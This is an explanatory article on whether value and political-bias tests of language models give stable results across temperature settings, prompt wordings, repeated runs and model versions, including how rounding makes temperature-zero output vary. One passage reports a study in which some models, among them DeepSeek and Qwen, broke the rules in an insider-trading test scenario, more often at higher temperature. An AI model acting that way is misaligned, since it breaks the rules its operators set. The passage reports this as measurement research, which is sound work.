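# Reproducibility of value tests on language models across temperature settings, repeated runs and model versions

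## What a value test measures and why its result can move

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (the *token*). Their answers to political and moral questions often lean one way, and researchers measure this lean with questionnaires made for people. They give the model a questionnaire, score its answers by the questionnaire's own rules, and publish the result as the model's position. The practice spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics have questioned the results almost from the start, chiefly because a model can give a different answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it, or asks a newer version.

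In an early example of the usual procedure, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, put the questions of four political quizzes to ChatGPT in the first days of December 2022. All four classed its answers as left-leaning, as he wrote in Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the chart from one of them, the Political Compass Test, in *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), along with Rozado's reading of ChatGPT as a mix of left-leaning and libertarian. About two weeks later Rozado repeated the quizzes and found that the answers had moved towards the centre. The newsletter quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* reports a move on three of the four quizzes, while his later paper reports two. He suspected that OpenAI had moderated the system. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT 15 tests, and 14 placed it on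 the left, a result he published in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023). He had also retaken some tests by hand and seen only mild variation, but usage limits kept him from doing this often enough to tell how much of the December shift was chance.

A *value probe* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give a model to measure the values or political positions its answers express. A *run* is one complete administration of a value probe to one model. Every run has a *configuration*, a particular combination of question wording, instruction, option order, answer format and language. Rozado's configurations often included the phrase "please choose one of the following", which pushed ChatGPT to take a stance. A *value signature* is the profile of scores, by item or by dimension, that a probe yields for one model. A point on the compass is a value signature reduced to two numbers.

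The model also needs a precise name. A *snapshot* is a dated, fixed model version that users can request by its own identifier. An *alias* is a general name that the provider can point at a different version. "ChatGPT" worked like an alias. Rozado's paper mentions versions of 30 November, 15 December and 9 January under that name, and combines two of them for one quiz, using December answers because the January version refused some questions. A later and much-cited study, Motoki et al. (2023), reported a left lean for "ChatGPT" after 100 rounds of the Political Compass questions. Willison's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* relayed an objection from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the experiment had run on an older GPT-3 model.

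### The main instruments

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each between −10 and +10.

Tests based on opinion surveys, such as those from the Pew Research Center, usually measure how closely a model's answers match those of a human group, such as Democrats or Republicans. Voting advice applications, which voters in several European countries use before elections, compare the answers with the positions of political parties. Questionnaires in the tradition of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as the Human Values Scale, describe a person in a sentence or two and ask how much the respondent resembles that person. The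 result is a profile over values such as security or benevolence. In forced-choice dilemmas, such as those in the MoralChoice dataset, the model reads about a situation and picks one of two possible actions.

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as stable results across time, contexts and raters, and validity as capturing what the test is meant to capture. Tests of people usually aim to measure a lasting trait, but the paper points out that this assumption is harder to apply to models because they are sensitive to prompts and settings. It uses words like "values" only for systematic patterns in a model's output and makes no claim about inner states. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, it might return the same left-wing score every time and still be a poor guide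 to what the model writes in an ordinary conversation.

### How the Political Compass turns answers into a point

The makers of the test keep the exact scoring rule private, but outsiders can recover it. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, filled in 372 answer sheets at random and submitted them to the public website. They fitted a linear formula to the coordinates returned for 322 of the sheets. On the other 50, the formula's typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale 20 points wide.

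Each statement counts on at most one axis. Eighteen count on the economic axis and 43 on the social axis. One, about restricting the ability of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies, counts on neither; Debevc and colleagues checked by hand that the score stays the same whichever option is chosen. An earlier reconstruction found 17 economic and 45 social statements, so the count is nearly but not entirely settled. Moving an answer from one extreme option to the other shifts the score by 1.11 on average for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. Both axes span 20 points, but the economic axis has fewer statements, so a single changed answer moves the economic score more than twice as far as the social one.

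If a model ignores the statements and picks options at random, the shifts in score on each item cancel out on average, so its mean position over many runs is (0, 0), the same as a convinced moderate's. Any single random run will probably miss the centre. Debevc and colleagues compute a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis for random answers, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Since no statement counts on both axes, roughly one random run in four should land in the left-libertarian quadrant.

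At least one real model, Gemma 3 1B, behaves much like this. It is the smallest of the eight open models in the same study, and it sits near the origin. To find out why, Debevc and colleagues took its most probable answer to each statement and calculated the share that pointed in the left-libertarian direction expected from earlier studies. The share was 0.50 on both axes, which is what random answers would give. Yet the model chose one of the two "strongly" options on 79% of the economic statements. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 0.71 and 0.70 on the same measure of direction. When the researchers instructed this larger model to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on the economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, which is closer to what one would expect of actual moderation.

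A model that always picks the same option produces a different artefact. Agreement counts as left on nine economic statements and as right on the other nine, so a constant answer scores zero on that axis. The social statements split 12 to 31, which leaves 19 that don't cancel. Each moves the point by half of 0.47, or about 0.23, for a total of about 4.4. Debevc and colleagues accordingly put a model that always picks the first option, which they identify as "strongly disagree", at about (0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half. The sign looks doubtful, because agreement sounds authoritarian on most of the social statements (for example, that abortion should always be illegal, or that children must above all learn discipline). Constant agreement should therefore move the point up, and constant disagreement should move it down by a similar amount.

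Debevc and colleagues present the options in four arrangements and average the results. A model that chooses only by position or answer letter then scores at the origin, (0, 0), but one that agrees with every statement still scores away from it. The test has been online since 2001, with no substantial revision that Debevc and colleagues know of, and nothing ties the origin to the middle of public opinion in any country today.

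### The left-libertarian finding

Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) placed 14 early language models on the political compass and found them in all four quadrants. The BERT family (older models that fill in missing words) was more authoritarian than the GPT series. Results for chat models were more uniform. In January 2023, Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 630 political statements and reported that it was pro-environmental and left-libertarian. Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) tested 24 chat models and placed most of them left of centre.

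Later work mostly confirms the left lean. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), among the more sceptical studies, analyses 88,110 responses from 11 models. It suggests that the Political Compass exaggerates the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and that measures of political bias are often unstable. Even so, instruction-tuned models came out further to the left than models without that tuning. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models and finds that 96.3% of their placements fall in the left-libertarian quadrant. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduces the left lean for six recent models on three instruments, and *PoliticsBench* (2026) finds it in all but one of eight models, the exception being Grok.

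The cause is less certain. Rozado pointed to training text written by largely left-leaning professionals, and to the people who rate a model's answers later in training. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, considers training on human ratings the likely mechanism. Results also vary with model size. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, larger models score further into the left-libertarian corner. Debevc and colleagues found the same pattern in the models they tested, but warn against taking it as stronger conviction, since a larger model may simply answer less randomly.

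The exact position is much less settled than the direction. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, collected 12 studies that had used the Political Compass on language models, all of which tested a version of GPT-3.5. The published coordinates include about (−7, −5) for the ChatGPT website and (−3, −5) for gpt-3.5-turbo. Another version, text-davinci-003, scored (0, −4) on the English test and (2, 3), which is in the right-authoritarian quadrant, on the Bangla test.

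### Four sources of movement

Part of this spread comes from sampling. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally draws one at random. A low *temperature* setting concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, eight did not report such settings, and six of those very likely asked each question only once at a non-zero default temperature. Studies disagree about how much this matters. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, find that standard generation settings barely affect the scores, while Debevc and colleagues find that a lower temperature hides uncertainty, which shows up instead as greater dependence on the prompt.

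The serving system, meaning the hardware and software on which a provider runs the model, may also change an answer even when the model and the question stay the same. Barmettler sent all queries through OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards them to providers, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed, and calls these settings deterministic. They remove the deliberate randomness, but small differences in how the servers carry out the calculation can remain.

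Changing a test's configuration, such as the wording of a prompt, can change the result a lot even when the meaning stays the same. When Röttger and colleagues rephrased the request for an opinion, GPT-3.5's position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Debevc and colleagues therefore split the variance of a score into *response entropy*, the spread of the model's answers to one fixed prompt, and *prompt sensitivity*, the part caused by changing the configuration.

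Finally, a result can move because the model version changes. In *POW* (2025), most providers' later models score further left than their earlier ones. These version changes are visible because the models have different names. But a provider can also replace the version behind an alias, and someone in Rozado's position then can't directly tell whether a different result comes from the replacement or from chance.

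*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) concludes from such fragility that when a model's political position changes with how it is measured, the change describes the model better than the position does. This seems fair for the coordinates but too strong for the direction of the lean, which has held up across many tests and models.

### Rerunning a study and replicating its conclusion

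An *exact rerun* repeats a value probe with the same configuration, snapshot and settings to check whether it gives the same numbers. A *replication* tests the same research question with a new instrument, new models or new wording to check whether the conclusion holds. Most of the early studies cannot be rerun exactly. Several teams typed their questions into the ChatGPT website, where the model version kept changing. Rutinowski and colleagues repeated each test ten times but did not publish their exact prompt. The general conclusion of those studies has still replicated.

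Barmettler's study reproduced the familiar left lean of language models on one test but not on another. Barmettler first put policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. For the eight leading models in the main comparison, agreement fell from the left-wing parties to the right-wing ones, with a mean correlation of −0.77 between a party's place on the left–right axis and its agreement with the model. Barmettler then gave the same eight models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and asked for a yes or a no. The mean correlation was +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with the centre and centre-right. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it would favour in the referenda. Two models, Grok and Mistral, answered no to 94% and 83% of the proposals, at similar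 rates for progressive and conservative ones, which resembles the constant answer that distorts the Political Compass.

Eight models is a small sample, and the two tests differed in more than subject matter. The second test had two answer options instead of four, and it used official party recommendations instead of individual politicians as the comparison. It is hard to tell how much of the reversal each change explains. Rerunning both tests exactly would not help, because each could give the same results as before and the two would still conflict.

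## Choosing the temperature

Every value probe runs at some temperature, even if the researcher just accepts the provider's default. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the visible randomness but leaves uncertainty in another form. Researchers who choose the temperature themselves often choose zero because it seems to remove chance from the result. A calculation with a single questionnaire item shows the uncertainty that remains.

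### How temperature changes one answer

For each possible next token, a model computes a number called a *logit*. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the options. A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between the logits, and one above 1 shrinks them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software switches to *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token.

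Suppose a questionnaire scores "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1, "strongly agree" as +2 and "strongly disagree" as −2, and a model's logits for these four answers are 2.0, 1.5, 0 and −1. The formula gives these probabilities and expected scores:

| Temperature | Agree | Disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
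| 1 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The model leans towards agreement in every row, but how strongly depends heavily on the temperature. At very high temperatures, all four options become almost equally likely and the expected score approaches zero. A researcher who asks the question once at T=1 sees only one of the four answers, not the expected score of 0.32, and in about 37% of runs that answer is on the "disagree" side.

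Now suppose rewording the statement without changing its meaning raises the logit for "disagree" from 1.5 to 2.1, just ahead of "agree". The greedy score jumps from +1 to −1, while the expected score falls only from 0.32 to 0.03 at T=1 and from 0.22 to 0.09 at T=2. Greedy decoding depends only on which option has the highest logit, so a small change in a logit has no effect on the greedy answer unless it changes which option that is, and then it can reverse the answer.

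### The law of total variance

The *law of total variance* separates the two kinds of movement in this example. For a score C and a configuration s, it states:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy, is the variance of the answers to one prompt, averaged over the configurations. It is not an entropy in the information-theory sense. The second term, prompt sensitivity, is the variance of the configurations' mean scores.

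If the old and new wordings above are equally likely, the item's variance divides as follows:

| Temperature | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.02 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.004 | 1.69 |

At T=1, for instance, the answers have a variance of 1.21 under the old wording and 1.24 under the new one, which average to 1.23. The two means, 0.32 and 0.03, each lie about 0.14 from their midpoint, and 0.14 squared is 0.02. Between T=0.5 and greedy decoding the total stays the same, but all of it ends up as prompt sensitivity. The model is as undecided between "agree" and "disagree" as before. (The total rises at T=2 because the two "strongly" options, which score further from zero, become more likely.)

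A researcher can measure response entropy by repeating the same prompt, but under greedy decoding every repeat should return the same answer, so the measured spread, and any error bars based on it, will be zero or close to it. Measuring prompt sensitivity requires changing the configuration. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives models the Political Compass test in three languages, uses T=0.5 and four runs because variability can't be estimated from deterministic answers.

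The same problem arises in ordinary accuracy tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only shift variance into a form that repetition can't reduce, or may bias the estimate. In his true/false example, going from T=1 to T=0 raises a variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and an expected value from 2/3 to 3/4. Two simple cases reproduce these figures. If a model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, those probabilities have a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding (T=0) turns each into 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3, but three quarters of them exceed one half, so greedy decoding raises the average to 3/4.

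### The temperature sweep by Debevc and colleagues

Debevc and colleagues tested this on the real Political Compass in September 2026. The eight open models they used were Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They read the logits at the point where the answer symbol would come, applied softmax to the four valid options alone, and computed the expected coordinate and its variance exactly, without having the models write out answers.

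Each configuration specified the language (one of 14), any introductory text, the wording of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the answer symbols and the order of the options. For models told to answer as a particular kind of person (a *persona*), it also specified the length and phrasing of that description. There are 134,400 possible configurations. For every combination of model, persona condition (none, centrist, or one of the four quadrants) and numerical precision of the model's weights (16, 8 or 4 bits), the researchers drew 300 configurations by Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads a sample evenly over the values of every factor. Each language therefore came up about 21 times in a set of 300, and each set covers 18,600 item-level answers.

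They then varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for the four largest models, leaving out the smaller ones, which stay near the origin at any temperature. Total volatility remained roughly flat. As the temperature fell, response entropy shrank and sensitivity to the prompt grew, as in the worked example.

Gemma's curves are relatively flat, and its signal and noise at T=0 are already close to their values at higher settings. Debevc and colleagues suggest that post-training made these models overconfident. If the leading option is 5 logits ahead of its nearest rival instead of 0.5, it holds over 99% of their combined probability at T=1, so lowering the temperature to zero changes almost nothing. Qwen's curves are much steeper, which suggests that these models keep more uncertainty between options. At T=1 prompt sensitivity is higher on the economic axis, but under greedy decoding Qwen's is higher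 on the social axis.

Debevc and colleagues recommend T=1 for three reasons. One of them, that T=1 maximises the recoverable political signal, does not fit their own curves. They measure this signal as the distance between the average positions of the different personas, and it falls steadily as temperature rises, so it is strongest at zero. The other two reasons are better supported. T=1 does not inflate prompt sensitivity, and the ratio of noise between the two axes is about what you would expect from the test's scoring weights. However, the evidence comes from four open models in two families, and from answer probabilities instead of written answers.

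Language was one of the largest factors in prompt sensitivity, often moving a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis with no persona, +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire, and −7.42 as a Marxist. The effect of changing the language is therefore small compared with that of a persona, but sizeable compared with the model's own lean. Changing the language usually left the order of the personas intact. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the coordinates about as much as French or German, so the pattern is not simply due to a scarcity of training text.

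Instruction wording, option order, answer symbols and persona wording also affected the result. The order of question and options had a smaller effect than language, and numerical precision had the smallest effect. With 5,400 configurations per model, almost any real effect reaches statistical significance, so Debevc and colleagues rightly judge the factors by the size of their effects.

### Studies that find little effect

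Several other studies report that temperature hardly matters. The most extensive, by Didenko and colleagues, uses a benchmark of 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. The benchmark places a model on two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, one running from sacred to secular and the other from obedient to emancipative. A model's score on each axis is the share of its answers that fall on one chosen side. The researchers tested 20 models at temperature zero and retested 11 of them at the temperature each vendor recommends.

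None of the 11 models showed a statistically significant difference between the two temperature conditions on either axis. The ranking of the models also barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.966 on the obedient–emancipative axis and 0.989 on the sacred–secular axis. Two of the models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers in the temperature-zero run, so there were in effect ten different models. Didenko and colleagues estimated that the rank correlations would be 1.000 if the two conditions differed only by run-to-run noise. The observed correlations were below the first percentile of the values expected from noise alone, so temperature did alter the ranking a little, but less than language, topic or the role that the scenario gave the model.

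Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built 15,000 four-option questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, with each option expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values. They ran GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and used a chi-squared test to compare how often each model chose each value across the three temperatures. The four statistics were 1.094, 2.103, 1.100 and 5.854, all far below 28.9, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with 18 degrees of freedom.

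Those numbers are suspiciously small. If the three sets of answers were independent samples from one distribution, the statistic would average 18, and a value as low as 5.9 would occur about three times in a thousand. The most likely reason is that the samples were not independent, since the models answered the same questions at every temperature and mostly picked the same options. If Huang and colleagues applied the test to counts of 15,000 answers per temperature, even the largest statistic means that the share of a value chosen in a tenth of the answers moved by at most 0.6 percentage points from its average. That would be good evidence of a small effect, and better evidence than the lack of significance. If they applied it to percentages, the test had little power and the same statistics are much weaker evidence.

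The check also covered only the scenarios, not the 40-item value questionnaire that Huang and colleagues gave the models. The questionnaire results varied more with the wording of the prompt, by 9.3% on average (the standard deviation relative to the mean) against 2.5% for the scenarios. If temperature interacts with wording, one would expect to see the effect in the questionnaire.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) reports a test of how well models imitate real voters. Nine open models were given the age, sex and political self-placement of 1,991 Chilean adults and chose between pairs of policy proposals at temperatures 0, 0.2 and 0.7. Averaged over the models, the choices matched the real person's in 54.2% of cases at T=0 and 54.0% at T=0.7. Guessing would score 50%, so accuracy could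 not have fallen much even if the higher temperature made the choices less consistent.

A second measure in the same study did change with temperature. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted a spatial model to each language model's own choices and measured how much better it predicted held-out choices than always guessing the more common answer. The margin was 0.170 at T=0 and 0.109 at T=0.7. The same data thus support "no effect" or "a clear effect" of temperature, depending on the outcome measured. At T=0, swapping the positions of the two Chilean proposals also changed between 16.6% and 31.2% of the choices that three of these models made. A test that used greedy decoding and only one order would miss this prompt dependence.

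Three smaller checks agree with the main results. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's preferences ranked 15 countries in nearly the same order at every temperature from 0 to 0.8 as at 1.0, with average rank correlations of at least 0.976. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) regenerated whole samples of simulated respondents with GPT, Gemini and Grok at 0.2 and 1.0 and found means and spreads very close to those at 0.5. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which measured odd preferences such as a liking for higher numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the higher number 79% of the time at 1.0, 75% at 0.7 and 76% at 0.1.

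The clearest counter-example concerns a rare behaviour, breaking the rules in an insider-trading scenario. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reran this published scenario at a range of temperatures and recorded how often each model did so. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every setting, and Mistral violated the rules consistently. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the violation rate rose by an order of magnitude with temperature. The choice of temperature changed a single model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points.

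The softmax formula predicts this pattern. If one of two options trails by 3 logits, its probability is about 0.25% at T=0.5 and 4.7% at T=1, roughly 19 times higher. Averaging over hundreds of items can hide such changes, but a test that counts rare or forbidden answers will show them in full.

### How both results can hold

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Debevc and colleagues also found that temperature barely changes the *total* volatility of the larger models. It changes how that volatility is divided between response entropy and prompt sensitivity, and most of the reassuring studies were not designed to detect this. Didenko and colleagues state that rephrasing the prompt was outside the scope of their work, so they could not have observed prompt sensitivity increasing at temperature zero.

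There is a hint of the same effect in a study that did vary the context of the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* compared a model's preferences across five deployment contexts and found significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons at T=1.0, but in 25 to 31 of 60 at lower temperatures. The differences themselves may not have grown, because less sampling noise makes a given difference easier to detect. Still, changing the temperature can change how context-dependent a model appears, even though the ranking of countries stays the same.

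Rankings are also less sensitive to temperature than individual scores. Raising the temperature pulls every model's expected score towards the middle, as in the first table above, but if it pulls them all by a similar proportion, their order stays the same. These studies are therefore more reliable for comparing how secular two models are than for reporting one model's coordinates. Many models also put most of their probability on one answer for most questions. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gives nearly the same result at every ordinary setting because few of its answers are close calls.

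A non-significant test can mean either that the difference is small or that the study was too small to detect it. Didenko and colleagues report Miller's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.03 with 80% power takes about 1,000 items, but their benchmark has 112 per axis. When they switched from English to Russian, scores moved by an average of 0.029 on one axis and 0.036 on the other. The noise they measured by splitting one condition's runs in half never exceeded 0.0013. Yet when they tested by scenario, only two of 22 comparisons were significant, and none were after correction for multiple testing. Testing by scenario checks whether a shift would carry over to new scenarios, and with 112 scenarios it will usually miss a shift of this size. It could also miss a temperature effect as large as the language effect.

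To show that two settings give equivalent results, a researcher has to specify in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the confidence interval for the observed difference lies entirely within that margin. If the margin is 0.03, an observed difference of 0.01 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07 is not significant, but it does not establish equivalence, because it is also compatible with a true difference of 0.06. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 would establish equivalence. None of these studies reports such a test for temperature, so their significance tests support at most the conclusion that no effect was detected.

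### Greedy, default, sweep or probabilities

Greedy decoding takes little compute, is easy to describe, and suits some questions. Debevc and colleagues use it in one analysis to test whether a model's answers to individual statements point in the same direction. Dividing all logits by the same number never changes which one is largest, so the most probable answer is the same at every temperature. Lower numerical precision also has little effect on it, and their measures moved by no more than 0.05 across the three precision levels. Greedy decoding is a poor way to estimate a position from one fixed prompt, because it gives a near-zero error bar to a score that a rewording might reverse. The serving system can also make greedy outputs vary between runs.

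The provider's default has the advantage of resembling what users actually meet, but it combines temperature with other settings. Debevc and colleagues used recommended settings for their chat experiments, with temperature 1.0 for Gemma 3 and 0.7 for Qwen 3 in its ordinary mode. These settings also included a *top-p* limit, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share, 0.95 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen. In the worked example, a limit of 0.80 at temperature 0.7 would leave only "agree" and "disagree", so the model could never give a "strongly" answer. When two models are tested at their defaults, one can therefore look more extreme than the other because of its sampling settings rather than its logits.

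Running a probe at several temperatures shows directly whether the conclusion depends on the setting, but it requires at least one full run of the probe per setting. The range is limited because responses become unusable at high temperatures. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models gave incoherent answers at 2.0. At 1.5, open models wrote readable text but missed the required format so often that the analysis skipped more than 70% of their responses, and the researchers settled on 1 for those models.

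*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with those of real populations, describes the choice of temperature as a compromise with no natural correct value. At low settings, the models gave only one answer to several questions, and at high settings more answers were invalid. The paper's broader conclusions held at every setting tested. Raising the temperature does not necessarily make the answers match people's, however. One of the models, a version of Phi-3 told to answer as particular people, gave less varied answers than the human respondents even at high temperatures.

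When a researcher has access to the logits, reading the answer probabilities directly is the most informative of the four. One pass through the model gives the whole distribution without sampling noise, and the effect of any temperature can be calculated from the formula. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) checked on two open models whether these probabilities match the models' sampled answers at T=1. They matched for Nemotron, whose sampled answers implied an effective temperature of 1.00. Qwen's implied 0.90, so its sampled answers were slightly more concentrated on the likelier option than its logits predicted.

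The method has two drawbacks. Providers of commercial models rarely expose these probabilities, as Didenko and colleagues note. It also measures the answer a model would give without writing anything first. When Debevc and colleagues let models write a free answer and then classified it, the models' coordinates differed from those under direct scoring by −0.65 on the economic axis and −0.72 on the social axis. The uncertainty intervals reached zero, and the comparison rests on only 12 matching configurations per model, so the difference is suggestive at best.

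For open models, the sensible design is to read the probabilities at T=1 and average over many configurations. For closed models, it seems best to sample at the provider's default temperature or at T=1, spread the runs over different configurations, and repeat part of the work at a second temperature to show the size of any shift. A greedy result from a single prompt is the weakest basis for a claim about a model's position.

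### Long answers and reasoning models

So far we have assumed the answer is one token. In a long answer, the model samples hundreds of tokens, each of which affects the ones that follow, so the result can't be read from a single set of logits. To measure a value signature from long answers, we have to generate several and compare them.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested five families of small open models, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They gave the models everyday moral dilemmas and contentious survey questions, and asked for a fixed number of arguments, most important first. GPT-4o then labelled each argument with values from a list of 301, and values that tended to appear early received high preference scores. For each question, Nair and Wang sampled ten answers at temperature 0.9 and correlated the value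 rankings from every pair of samples.

Models were more consistent after assistant training, and more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on topics such as crime or technology. The OLMo 7B family showed low consistency, and most of its correlations were not significant. The values that models expressed in long answers correlated only weakly with those implied by their short choices. Because Nair and Wang used one temperature, their results don't show how much of the inconsistency a lower setting would remove. A lower setting would not affect the gap between short and long answers, because that gap is a difference in configuration.

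Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't accept a temperature setting. The GPT model in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* permits only 1.0, so the paper's temperature sweep covers only Gemini and Claude models. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it and to 0.01 elsewhere. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can spot passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, requested temperature zero from six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. When a provider rejected the parameter, *BAIT* resent the request without it, and that model ran at its default temperature. This is a reasonable fallback, and the paper documents it, but a table headed "temperature 0" can therefore contain models running at different settings.

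Reading the probabilities does not solve the problem either, because the final answer depends on reasoning that the model samples afresh each time. The logits at the answer position reflect only one of many possible chains of reasoning. Reasoning can also shift the result. Debevc and colleagues compared Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode on and off across matched configurations. With reasoning on, the median spread of scores was 0.56 times as large on the social axis and 0.85 times as large on the economic axis, and the average economic position moved 0.33 points to the left. Each mode ran at its own recommended settings (temperature 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without, with different top-p limits), so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of sampling.

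Reasoning may make little difference on forced choices. Didenko and colleagues found that five models gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% to 97% of items. A researcher who can't set the temperature can still measure response entropy by repeating the probe at the default temperature, and should report that default as part of the result.

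## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer twice

Hosted models often return different text for the same request under greedy decoding, even though it involves no random draw. Fixing a random seed doesn't help, because a seed only affects random draws. The text varies because of numerical differences in the arithmetic that produces the logits. These differences are usually tiny, and their effect on a value probe depends largely on how much text the model writes before it answers.

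### From rounding to a different answer

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This rounding means that the order of the additions can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which reports that adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

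A model's logits are computed from a very large number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that answers vary because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), for example, names GPU concurrency as the reason temperature zero isn't deterministic. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same result each time, down to the last bit. Language models also rarely need the kind of addition whose order depends on which core finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers.

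A server, though, processes each user's request together with a changing set of other users' requests, in a *batch* whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up the sums in whatever way is efficient for that size. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers, but with a small one several cores may share a row and combine their subtotals. The order of addition therefore changes with the load on the server, which changes the last digits of the logits. Servers may also process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning, and both can alter the order too.

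At temperature zero, the model picks the token with the highest logit, so a small shift in the logits changes the answer only if it changes which token is highest. This can happen when two tokens are nearly tied. If the logits for "agree" and "disagree" are 2.00 and 1.99, and a different batch size raises the second by 0.02, the answer switches from "agree" to "disagree".

### Why long answers are more exposed

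When a model answers a forced-choice item with a single token, rounding error can change the answer only if the top options are nearly tied. In a long answer, rounding error can change any token where there is a near-tie. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the later logits can differ by far more than rounding error. If every token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a one-token answer would change 0.1% of the time, a 100-token answer about 10% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time. In practice, the chance varies from token to token because a change requires a near-tie.

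Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the calculation routines with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the batch caused the differences, although it covers one model and one prompt.

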